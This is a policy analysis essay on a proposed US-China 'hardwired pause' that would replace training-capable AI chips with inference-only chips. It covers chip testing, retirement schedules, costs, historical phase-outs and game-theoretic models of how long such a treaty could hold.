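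Another concern is quality, because Taalas stored each weight in only three to six bits to fit the model onto one chip. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor who has worked on the company's models, says that this clearly reduces quality, but that the priority was to prove the approach worked at all. The next version, the HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format and should arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It may resolve the concern about quality, but not the one about scale unless Taalas also connects many chips.

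Exstill is no closer to running a frontier model. Its larger design holds 4 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 250 chips at that density. Manohararajah and Thangarasa instead intend the chip to sit beside the ordinary accelerator running a frontier model and take over small, urgent tasks, such as drafting tokens for the large model to check. In their simulations, this drafting makes large open models respond up to 6.6 times faster.

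A hardwired pause needs chips that can serve a frontier model and reliably prevent training, and no current chip does both. Those that come closest to preventing training cannot yet serve a frontier model. Fixed or built-in designs seem more likely than programmable ones to meet both requirements, because connecting more chips is a familiar kind of engineering problem, while proving that nobody will ever find a way to train on a programmable chip is not.

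Companies have some commercial interest in solving it. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD announced the purchase on 6 August 2026, and Nexithon Technologies says the companies expected to complete it in the fourth quarter. The obvious business risk is that a better model appears soon after a factory has built an old one into silicon. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive, because frontier models would stop changing so quickly. This is plausible for customers, though a company with a closed model might hesitate to give its weights to a chip factory.

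### How to test "impractical for training"

A treaty would need to define "impractical" with a number. One option is the slowdown, which is how many times longer a group of candidate chips would take to do the same training as an equal number of H100s. The necessary slowdown depends on how many chips an evader might divert from legal work. The table shows the slowdown needed to make an Astra-sized run take ten years. Its last column assumes that training methods continue to improve threefold a year for two years, so the run needs only a ninth of the computation.

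| Chips diverted | Slowdown needed today | Slowdown needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 times | 23 times |
| 100,000 | 25 times | 230 times |
| 1 million | 250 times | 2,300 times |

A government could hardly divert a million chips without anyone noticing the missing services. It might therefore be sensible to require at first that inference-only chips train several hundred times slower than an H100, which would allow for 100,000 diverted chips and two years of progress. A chip that trains only ten times slower would not meet this requirement, even though no company would choose it for training.

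The people who measure the slowdown should not work for the chip's maker. They would need the full design, enough time and money to write their own software, and permission to change the chip's settings and connections. A maker's statement that its software does not support training would prove very little, as the experience with Inferentia suggests. Testers would also have to train models on linked groups of chips of different sizes, because a weakness in the links may not show up on a single chip.

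Testers should also measure how much a candidate chip helps other hardware train, which testing it alone would miss. For example, they could add 1,000 candidates to a cluster of 100 training-capable chips and pass the candidates if the cluster trains hardly any faster. They should repeat the test with reinforcement learning and with adapters. The gain is likely to be much larger with reinforcement learning. A card like the HC1 cannot train a whole model, so these combined tests would be more informative than the slowdown.

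Tests should also measure how well the chip does inference, including reading long prompts. A chip that was bad at both training and inference would pass the training test, but data centres would need so many of them that together they might again be capable of dangerous training. Chips should therefore be compared by how much training somebody could do with the number needed to provide a given inference service.

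Approvals would have to expire, perhaps after a year or two, because a new training method could work on a chip that had already passed. Inspectors would also need to compare samples from the factory with the version the testers examined. Both governments would want to see the evidence, but they would have reason to keep the details secret, since evaders could use a good report on how to train on a restricted chip.

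## How would training-capable chips be replaced?

In the hardwired pause, owners would give up their training-capable chips once factories were making inference-only chips in large numbers. In Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday state this condition but give no date, production target or order for retiring the old chips. Past chip projects give a rough idea of how long the new chips would take.

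### When could the first old chips go?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows at least two years, and possibly four, for designing and testing an inference-only chip. Commercial projects have taken about as long, even though no rival government had to test the results. OpenAI's Jalapeño took less than two years. The chip start-up Etched took three years from its first bet on inference to a complete system running customers' work, according to the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Google was well into developing its second TPU in May 2016 and deployed it twelve months later, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

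Factories then need months to make, package and install the first large batches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that even an established Nvidia chip's shipping schedule depends on packaging slots and factory capacity reserved long in advance. Older and newer AI chips compete for the same limited manufacturing capacity, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), so a pause would ease this shortage by halting production of training-capable chips and freeing capacity for their replacements. Some designs would hardly need the scarcest inputs. AI Central reports that Taalas's HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

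Once production was running, factories could replace the whole stock in about two years in the fast case. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If the present stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents has grown at that pace, factories made roughly 14 million of them in the past year. At that rate, replacing the whole stock would take about a year and a half. The two-year estimate allows for the many defective chips that new designs usually produce at first.

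| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Design and independent testing | 2 years | 4 years |
| First large batches made and installed | 6 months | 1 year |
| Replacement of the old stock | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total | 4.5 years | 9 years |

On these estimates, the first training-capable chips would be retired two and a half to five years after work on the new chip began. If that work began on the first day of a ten-year pause, no declared training-capable chips would remain for the last one to five and a half years of the pause. Governments could gain time by paying for the design before they agreed on a pause.

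Some replacements could arrive much earlier. If Taalas can make cards in about two months, as it claims, data centres could move small models to hardwired cards in the first year. But small models probably account for only a modest part of the load, and the chips that serve frontier models would have to be replaced later.

### How much new capacity is enough?

A treaty could require the first training-capable chips to be retired on a fixed date, once factories reached a set output of inference-only chips, or whenever an owner installed a replacement. A fixed date is easy to enforce but could shut down services if the new chips were late. An output target avoids that problem, but a government that wanted to keep its old chips could slow down the factories. If each chip is retired only when its replacement is installed, owners can delay by not ordering replacements. The safest rule would probably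 tie retirements to output and set a final date that could be postponed only if both governments agreed.

The rule should measure the new chips' output by the service they provide, not by their arithmetic capacity. Yuan and Long report that a GPU uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity while generating text. If the figure were 5%, a chip with a tenth of the GPU's arithmetic capacity and enough memory could take over the work. A count in H100-equivalents would treat that chip as only a tenth of a replacement. Inspectors could instead measure how many tokens per second each chip produces on approved models. They would need a separate measure for reading prompts, which may still depend on GPUs.

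Growing demand could also use up the new chips before owners could retire any old ones. Suppose the old stock provides 100 units of service, factories add 30 units in the first year, and demand grows by 20. If owners meet all the new demand, they can retire only 10 units of old capacity, and retiring the whole stock at that rate would take ten years. A treaty that reserved half of all new output for replacement would let them retire 15 units, but some customers would face a shortage.

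### Which chips go first?

If owners chose the order, they would retire their oldest chips first because these cost the most to run per answer. That would do little for security, because older chips contribute less to training. An Nvidia A100 from 2020 has about a third of an H100's speed, so an owner could give up a quarter of its chips and keep nearly all its training power. A retirement schedule therefore has to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, even though that unit is a poor measure of inference.

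A better order would start by breaking up the clusters that could train a frontier model fastest. As calculated earlier, 100,000 H100s need about five months for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, and 10,000 need about four years. If owners reduced each large site to at most 10,000 old chips, with only slow links to other sites, nobody could do such a run quickly without first moving chips, which inspectors would notice. The danger would then fall sooner than the total number of chips. Owners should also replace small, scattered clusters early, because each takes up inspectors' time but holds few chips.

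The two powers would also have to agree on how to divide the cuts. In the earlier illustration, the United States has 70% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14 million, and China has 15%, or 3 million. If both retired a quarter of their original stock each year, both would finish after four years, but at the end of the third year the United States would still have 3.5 million and China 750,000. If both retired the same number each year, the United States would still have 11 million when China ran out. Equal percentages are easier to defend, but China would have reason to fear the last year. The United States could reassure China by making faster cuts at the start, so that both countries entered that year with similar stocks. American officials who want to protect their lead would find this hard to accept.

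### Why the last chips matter most

If owners retire a quarter of the original 20 million chips every year, 5 million will be left after three years, a cut of 75%. Those would still be enough for fifty clusters of 100,000, any one of which could complete an Astra-sized run in about five months. To leave fewer than 100,000 chips in total, governments would have to retire more than 99.5% of the stock.

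Better training methods make the remaining chips more dangerous in the meantime. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, slightly below the factor of 3 used earlier. The last two columns of the table show how many of today's chips, using today's methods, would have the same training power as the remaining stock.

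| End of year | Chips left | Clusters of 100,000 | Equivalent today, at the 2019–2026 rate | Equivalent today, if methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | 200 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 1 | 15 million | 150 | 38 million | 22.5 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 100 | 65 million | 22.5 million |
| 3 | 5 million | 50 | 83 million | 16.9 million |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

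At the recent rate of progress in training methods, the last 5 million chips could do four times as much useful training as all 20 million could at the start. The slower rate may be closer to what would happen in a pause. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods have historically depended on growth in computing power. A pause would stop that growth and might also restrict the research. They also caution that a full measure of progress would have to include performance on practical tasks and how the gains vary with scale, so a figure based on GPT-2 may not apply to frontier models. But even at the slower rate, the first two years of cuts would only offset the progress in methods.

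Hidden chips become more important as the declared ones disappear. If the census missed 1.5% of the stock, the 300,000 hidden chips would add little to the 20 million declared ones. Once owners had retired all but 300,000 of the declared chips, the hidden ones would make up half the world's training-capable hardware. A government that suspected its rival of hiding chips would want to keep a reserve of its own, so neither side would dare to meet a final deadline for retiring them all. Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem, because a few secret warheads matter much more when nobody else has any. To avoid such a deadline, the two powers could keep a small reserve in jointly guarded scientific preserves, so that a cheat would not be the only one able to train, or they could postpone the final cuts until a second census had confirmed the first.

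### Storage, destruction or a second use

Destroying the old chips would keep them out of a renewed race most reliably, while storing them would let governments reverse the decision. The choice can be judged by breakout time, the measure that *AI Breakout Time* borrows from nuclear diplomacy. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 GPUs at a site in Memphis in about four months. If a cheating government needed as long to reassemble stored chips, and six months to have a factory make 100,000 new ones of an old design, the breakout times for an Astra-sized run would be roughly these:

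| Where the old chips are | Time to get a working cluster | Time to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running inference in one large cluster | Days | 5 months | 5 months |
| In sealed storage | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Destroyed, with factories able to make more | 10 months | 5 months | 15 months |

Destroying chips adds only about half a year to the breakout time if factories can easily return to the old designs. To add more, inspectors would also have to collect the masks, the stencils used to print chips, and monitor what the factories make. Governments could meanwhile lengthen the breakout time for stored chips by keeping the processors in one country and the switches that connect them in another.

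Another disadvantage of storage is that millions of stored chips would let laboratories catch up faster if the pause ended suddenly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops for a year and then partly catches up because the available computing power has grown in the meantime. An early pause still reduces total risk in this scenario, adding 0.028 to the measure of accumulated danger during the wait and removing 0.201 afterwards. But this assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster than that, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit.

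If chips were stored rather than destroyed, the world could use them again once there were methods to make stronger models safe. But most of the stored chips would be old by then. After nine years in a warehouse, an H100 would probably not be worth the electricity to run it. China might still prefer storage because, if both sides destroyed their chips and the pause then collapsed, the United States and its allies could rebuild faster with their better factories.

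A sensible compromise would be to store retired chips for a year or two, in case the new ones proved unreliable, and then destroy them. A few could go to the scientific preserves. Selling the rest to other users would leave them available for training, and there is no known way to turn a GPU into a chip that is useful for inference but useless for training.

### What would the change cost, and who would pay?

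Companies have invested heavily in the present system. The four largest cloud companies planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. The paper argues that the companies won't slow down because they have bet this money on speed.

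This is convincing as political analysis, but it overstates what a hardwired pause would destroy. The buildings, power lines and cooling systems would remain useful, and companies could switch their orders for future GPUs to inference-only chips. Investors counting on growth from ever stronger models would still lose heavily, but the training ban would cause those losses even if no chips were replaced.

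The chips would lose much of their value before anyone retired them. Twenty million H100-equivalents at $31,000 each cost about $620 billion when new. In the fast case, even the newest chips would be two and a half years old at the first retirement. If their value fell evenly to zero over four years and owners gave up a quarter of the stock each year, the first quarter would be worth about $58 billion, the second about $19 billion, and the rest nothing. A buyback at book value would therefore cost at most about $77 billion, an eighth of the price of buying everything on the first day.

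Owners would ask for more than this. With no new training-capable chips for sale, old ones would be scarce, and an owner who expected the pause to collapse would value them highly. Governments could limit these demands by publishing, when the pause began, a list of prices that would fall over time.

Customers would also face a shortage of computing capacity while waiting for new chips. CNAS reports that American AI companies already cannot get enough chips. A training ban would help at first, since chips that had been training models could serve customers instead. If half the stock had been used for training and research, capacity for customers would double. But if demand doubled every year, it would use up the added capacity within a year, leaving a shortage of at least eighteen months before the first replacements arrived. More efficient software would shorten that period, and customers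 unable or unwilling to pay higher prices would go without.

Governments could avoid part of the shortage if factories kept making training-capable chips for monitored sites until the new design was ready. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows monitored production. Continued production would leave more chips to retire later and, on Gan's model, less time to respond to cheating. A limited quota for essential services seems reasonable, but unrestricted production would undermine the replacement plan.

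Small companies could suffer most from the replacement of chips, as they could from a closed list of models. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Replacing chips could add to that advantage, since chipmakers would naturally build their first hardwired cards for the most popular models. A company with fewer customers might have to run its model on old GPUs until the final date and then have nowhere to run it. Regulators could prevent this by reserving some chips with loadable weights for smaller developers.

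It would be fair for owners to pay for replacements they would have bought anyway, since AI chips last only a few years. Public money should cover the extra cost of the pause, such as retiring chips early or buying replacements that cost more than ordinary chips. A levy on frontier companies could raise some of this money, since a pause would protect their existing models from newer competitors. If the buyback cost $77 billion over two years, it would equal about 5.5% of the four cloud companies' spending over that period, assuming they spent as much each year as they planned to spend in 2026.

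### Would a fixed list of models make specialised chips pay?

A pause would make a card with a built-in model a safer purchase. Suppose a card costs $12,000 and saves its owner $1,000 a month compared with a GPU. The owner loses half the purchase price if customers abandon the model after six months, but saves $48,000, four times the price, if they use it for four years.

Hardwired cards could make inference much cheaper. Taalas claims a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens on its small model, compared with about two cents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips on similar models and six cents for Groq's, according to AI Central. Nobody has independently tested the claim, and it is weak evidence about the cost of running frontier models. AI Central adds that many businesses keep the same model version for months or years once they have built products around it, so there may be some demand for hardwired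 cards even without a pause.

A fixed list would also create risks for buyers. If reviewers removed a model from the list, every card with that model would become scrap that day. Towards the end of a ten-year pause, few companies would buy cards with old models if they expected new models to be legal in a year. The last GPUs, which matter most for security, would then be the hardest to replace at a profit. Governments could guarantee a minimum price for cards whose models they removed, and pay directly for replacements in the final years. Chips with a fixed architecture but loadable weights, like Exstill's, would need fewer guarantees because an owner could load another approved model with the same architecture.

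### Three earlier phase-outs

**The Montreal Protocol** shows that a schedule can begin before all the substitutes exist. In 1987 it required developed countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992, and developed countries ended almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid the extra costs of their conversion. Exemptions covered uses without a good alternative, including asthma inhalers, and some CFC inhalers stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2013. A chip treaty could likewise start with modest cuts, tighten them as factories showed they could make the replacements, and give hospitals or scientific laboratories exemptions that expire.

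Two weaknesses of the ozone agreement are just as relevant. It restricted the production of CFCs but did not require owners to destroy what was already in refrigerators and insulating foam, and these stocks leaked for decades. Some of the first substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs, so governments later had to phase them out too. If an inference-only chip turned out to be capable of training, a compute pause would likewise require replacing millions of chips a second time.

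The 1993 uranium agreement made disarmament profitable for Russia, which diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as power-station fuel for about $17 billion. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity during that period, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. American monitors could observe the dilution, and payments depended on delivery. Disputes over price interrupted shipments in the late 1990s.

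Unlike the uranium, retired chips have no second use that ordinary customers would pay for. Governments could create a similar incentive by giving owners a discount on inference-only chips for each old chip that inspectors saw destroyed. The uranium deal also left Russia with several hundred tonnes of weapons-grade material, which was tolerable because the deal was meant to shrink a huge surplus. Under a hardwired pause, governments would also have to deal with the old chips that remain.

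**The destruction of chemical weapons** is the closest parallel to that last part. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy the weapons they had declared, with interim targets of 1% after three years, 20% after five and 45% after seven. It allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia finished in 2017. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock by January 2012 but didn't finish until July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. People near the remaining sites had opposed incineration, so the army had to develop other methods and build facilities for them. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion in total.

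Shredding chips is far easier than neutralising nerve gas, so delays under a chip treaty would more likely come from services that still depended on the last GPUs than from technical problems with destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention survived its missed deadlines because the weapons were under guard and inspectors could see steady progress. Missing a deadline for chips would be more serious, since the chips would still be running and could return to training within days. If an owner missed a deadline, inspectors could at least disconnect its remaining chips from one another and allow only work that a small group of chips can do.

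The convention has also succeeded only with weapons that governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete, and investigators blamed its forces for further chemical attacks. Similarly, governments could still have hidden chips after every declared one was destroyed, so the search for them would have to continue.

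## How long could the arrangement hold?

Holliday told Nautilus that the hardwired pause would be a "temporary but durable stop" on frontier training for "maybe 10 years", if the United States and China both took part. He, Eichengreen and Fithian write in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The pause could end sooner if one government decided that cheating was worth the risk, or if a dangerous training run came to need so few chips that inspectors could not find them.

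### Why either side might keep its promise

The three researchers describe the pause as a repeated game, in which players face the same choice again and again and can react to each other's earlier choices. A government that cheats may gain at first but then loses the benefits of the agreement for years.

Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each government, a year of racing is worth 1, and a year of secret progress while the other side waits is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out after a year and the race resumes, the cheating government gains 0.7 once and loses 1.5 in every later year. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a government that values each year less than about a third as much as the year before, and few governments are that impatient.

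But this argument holds only if the game continues. If a year of secret work gave one country a lasting military advantage, the other might be unable to punish it. The three also admit that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training methods improve. Chip factories would need strict monitoring throughout.

### Gan's agreement clock

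Gan's November 2026 model uses the same values for a one-round contest. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. The follower then resumes development in secret. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, so the leader has 12 months to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

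If the follower cheats and the leader reacts in time, the two countries race, which is worth 1 to the follower. If the leader reacts too late, the follower gets 3.2. Honest restraint is worth 2.5, so the follower does better by not cheating once the leader has at least a 32% chance of catching it in time.

The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach that 32% chance of detection. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to reach 32% within 6.9 months, but no sooner.

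In the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, while neither country's AI systems improve. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, which leaves less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Leader's time to respond | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.00)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
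| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9 in the base case, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The later date depends partly on the example's assumption of a 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. With a longer pause, the same equations give a limit of about month 37.

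Gan calls these dates conditional boundaries, not estimated treaty lifetimes, and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes move the dates a lot. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the base case would end at month 10.9. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, it would last until month 25.5.

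The six-month lag, at least, looks realistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This fits a follower that learns much from the leader. If China came to rely more on its own research, the leader would have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the base cost of monitoring, the agreement could not start.

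Another assumption in the model is that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of AI first. If only that final level mattered, the follower would gain much less from its secret advance.

### If factories stop adding chips

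The hardwired pause would halt production of training-capable chips, which would remove the cause of the shrinking response time in Gan's model. With computing power and training methods both frozen, the leader would have about 15 months to respond at any point in the pause, according to the same model. The agreement could then hold indefinitely, as long as the model's other inputs stayed the same.

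Methods would probably keep improving, though. A method that needs a third of the computation has much the same effect as three times as many chips, so it can go into the equations as extra computing power. Changing the growth rate in this way, for a pause long enough not to end first, gives these approximate limits:

| What changes during the pause | Limit at the base monitoring cost | Limit at half that cost |
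|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every six months | Month 19 | Month 37 |
| No new chips, but methods improve threefold a year | Month 25 | Month 47 |
| No new chips, and methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Month 75 | Month 130 |
| Neither chips nor methods change | None | None |

If methods keep improving at the recent rate, halting chip production would extend the pause by only about six months at the base cost. The pause lasts ten years only if research also slows sharply and monitoring becomes cheaper. Both are possible, but together they are much harder to achieve than closing a few factories.

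These dates are too pessimistic in one respect. The follower in the model uses its whole development programme to cheat, which would be hard with inspectors inside its data centres. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower that could hide only a tenth of its chips would do its own research at about a third of the speed. Retiring old chips would reduce the danger further if few remained hidden.

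### When would a small cluster be enough?

The other threat to a long pause is that a forbidden run eventually fits into a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. An Astra-sized run takes about 100,000 chips today. If that number falls threefold every year, it reaches 16, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised, after about eight years (ln(100,000 ÷ 16) ÷ ln 3 = 8.0). If it falls 1.5-fold a year, reaching 16 takes almost 22 years.

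| Yearly fall in the chips needed | Until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.1 years |

The slowest rate is a guess about what would happen during a pause, while the others come from past progress. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the figure of about 2.5 comes from Cunningham and colleagues' study of GPT-2. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to responsibly promise that a pause would last ten years.

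The column for 10,000 chips is the most worrying, because inspectors can reliably find a site of roughly that size only if nobody is trying to hide it. An Astra-sized run would still need more than 10,000 chips after ten years only if methods improved by no more than 26% a year. If inspectors learned to find clusters of 1,000 chips, that limit would rise to 58% a year.

Repeating Astra would not advance the frontier, so there is some extra margin. If a dangerous successor needed ten times as much computation, every date in the table would be about two years later at the threefold rate and almost six years later at the 1.5-fold rate. But nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so governments should not count on this margin.

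### Would a pause slow the search for better methods?

A pause would probably slow this research but not stop it. Under the square-root assumption above, if the computing power used for research were cut to a hundredth, research would still move at a tenth of its former speed. That assumption comes from a scenario, not from measurements of research during a pause.

Direct limits on research would further slow the improvement of AI methods. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. The Mint article discusses controls on chips and machines but proposes no research limits, even though the ten-year claim depends on how fast methods improve. A government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, because relatively few people can advance the frontier. This safeguard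 would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A rate of 1.5-fold a year therefore seems plausible only if limits on research are effective and no permitted model can replace the researchers. If either condition fails, governments should plan for a rate closer to the recent one. At that rate, a pause that depends on finding large clusters might become unreliable within two to four years.

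### Will states cheat anyway?

Critics point out that more countries have acquired nuclear weapons than the five the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised. But few of the others broke a promise not to. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had a bomb before it opened for signature in 1968. North Korea joined in 1985, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday read the nuclear record more favourably than the critics do, and conclude in Mint that an agreement on AI is worth trying.

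North Korea is the most useful case for judging a pause. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration in 1992, fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Other governments had time to respond but could not agree on a response that worked. With AI they might have only months, so they would need to agree in advance on what each side may do after a breach.

*Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a case of rivals checking each other. The treaty lasted from 1988 to 2019, much longer than the proposed ten years, but its inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Inspections under a compute pause would have to continue even after the old chips were gone, because somebody could always make new ones.

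A threat to punish violations also has to be believable. *The Closing Window* suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish a violation, in extreme cases with military force. Gan finds that the simplest punishment, restarting development, may not be a believable threat at first. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the AI scenario behind the model, the leader would rather keep waiting than join it, and the follower would know this. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work. At the base monitoring cost, cooperation could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Sanctions might be a better punishment, since they do not add to the danger.

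A government might also leave because its position has improved. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has little reason to accept a ceiling now, because it is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. This is mainly an argument against joining, but it could also apply during a pause. If China built its own complete chip supply chain in the fifth year, the terms it accepted in the first year might look poor. The agreement would need regular reviews at which a country in that position could gain something without leaving.

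Cheaper monitoring would help, whatever the motive for cheating. AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would rely more on people than on new technology, so it could cost much less than fitting sensors to millions of chips. But it would also expose far more secrets, and Gan's model doesn't count that loss of security because its costs include only resources. A government might therefore reject the inspections even if they saved money.

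### Progress without large training runs

Some progress would continue even if nobody cheated. Developers could make existing models more useful by letting them work on a problem for longer. *The Closing Window* warns that this approach might eventually produce dangerous capabilities without any new training. If that took a lot of computing power, it would probably happen in large data centres that inspectors already watched, but the inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training.

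Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. An Astra-sized run would need 6,250 clusters of 16 chips, which would be extremely hard to organise in secret today. But frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train this way. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unsupervised clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. A capable state might disguise the transfers, though, and a lower chip limit would bring many harmless machines under supervision.

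Both problems would be worse if the pause began late. As *AI Breakout Time* points out, stronger models speed up work on their successors, so anyone who cheated would have less progress left to make and better tools for making it.

### Would development restart too fast?

A pause can build up an overhang, meaning unused computing power or knowledge that lets development jump forward when the restrictions end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power quadruples each year, so a laboratory that waits a year can do research twice as fast with the same share of its chips. If that growth continued for five years, research could restart about 32 times as fast.

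The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem with chips, because developers would have to wait for new hardware. But training methods would still improve. If they improved 1.5-fold a year for ten years, 100,000 new chips could do the work of nearly 6 million today. At the threefold rate, the first small cluster of new chips might be enough for a dangerous training run.

Similar cases in other technologies would be useful evidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady growth, a pause, then a rapid return to the old trend. A commenter on the forum version suggested warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction for ten years, and a later treaty extended the stop to 1936. The commenter counted ten new American battleships and 141 aircraft carriers after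 the limits ended.

The Second World War explains most of that construction, so the case is weak evidence that a pause itself causes a surge, but it is better evidence of how states behave under a limit. According to the same reader, American designers improved their ships within the permitted weight, while Britain used a loophole. Once the limits ended, the US Navy built mostly a different kind of ship. AI developers might similarly return with hardware and methods the original rules did not anticipate.

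Governments could use an overhang for safety instead of speed. The companion paper to Gan's agreement model calculates that, after a year's wait, a laboratory could follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or to serving customers. This would work only if the rules for the restart limited the share of computing power used for training, since a company in a race would otherwise use as much as it could.

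### What would end the pause?

Scher and colleagues would end the halt once developers can build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project would end it once rules for supervised training are ready or, in Plan A, in 2040. The article in Mint gives no test for restarting training, and its ten-year figure is an estimate of how long the pause could last, not how long it would need to last.

How long the arrangement needs to last depends mainly on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured in a usable way. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory that spends all its computing power on safety needs about 17 months to make the most advanced model in the scenario meet a monthly risk limit. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, it would need about 14 years. A fixed end date could therefore be far too early or much later than necessary.

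The benefits of a longer pause also depend on what happens after it. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause of two years cuts this to 7%, three years to 2.3% and four years to 1.5%, so most of the benefit comes early. But these figures assume that the first country to finish development also removes the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%. Before restarting, each government would therefore need evidence that both its own systems and the other's were safe.

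A safety test has the opposite weakness to a fixed date, because the two governments may never agree that anyone has passed it. They could combine the two approaches by setting a ten-year term with a review every two years. They could extend the term together, or end it early if independent testers in both countries agreed that stronger models would be safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was somewhat similar, with an initial term of 25 years that its members extended indefinitely in 1995.

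The restart could be gradual. Governments could release a limited number of new training-capable chips to inspected sites, let developers train slightly stronger models, and test the models before raising the limit. Under the hardwired pause, control of chip production would make this easier to enforce than it would be with 20 million old chips still in use.

The treaty would also need terms for early withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, while the naval treaty required two years. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a country whose old chips had been destroyed would need about 15 months to build a new cluster and complete an Astra-sized run. A notice period longer than that, with inspections continuing until it expired, would give the remaining members time to respond before the departing government could legally begin that work.
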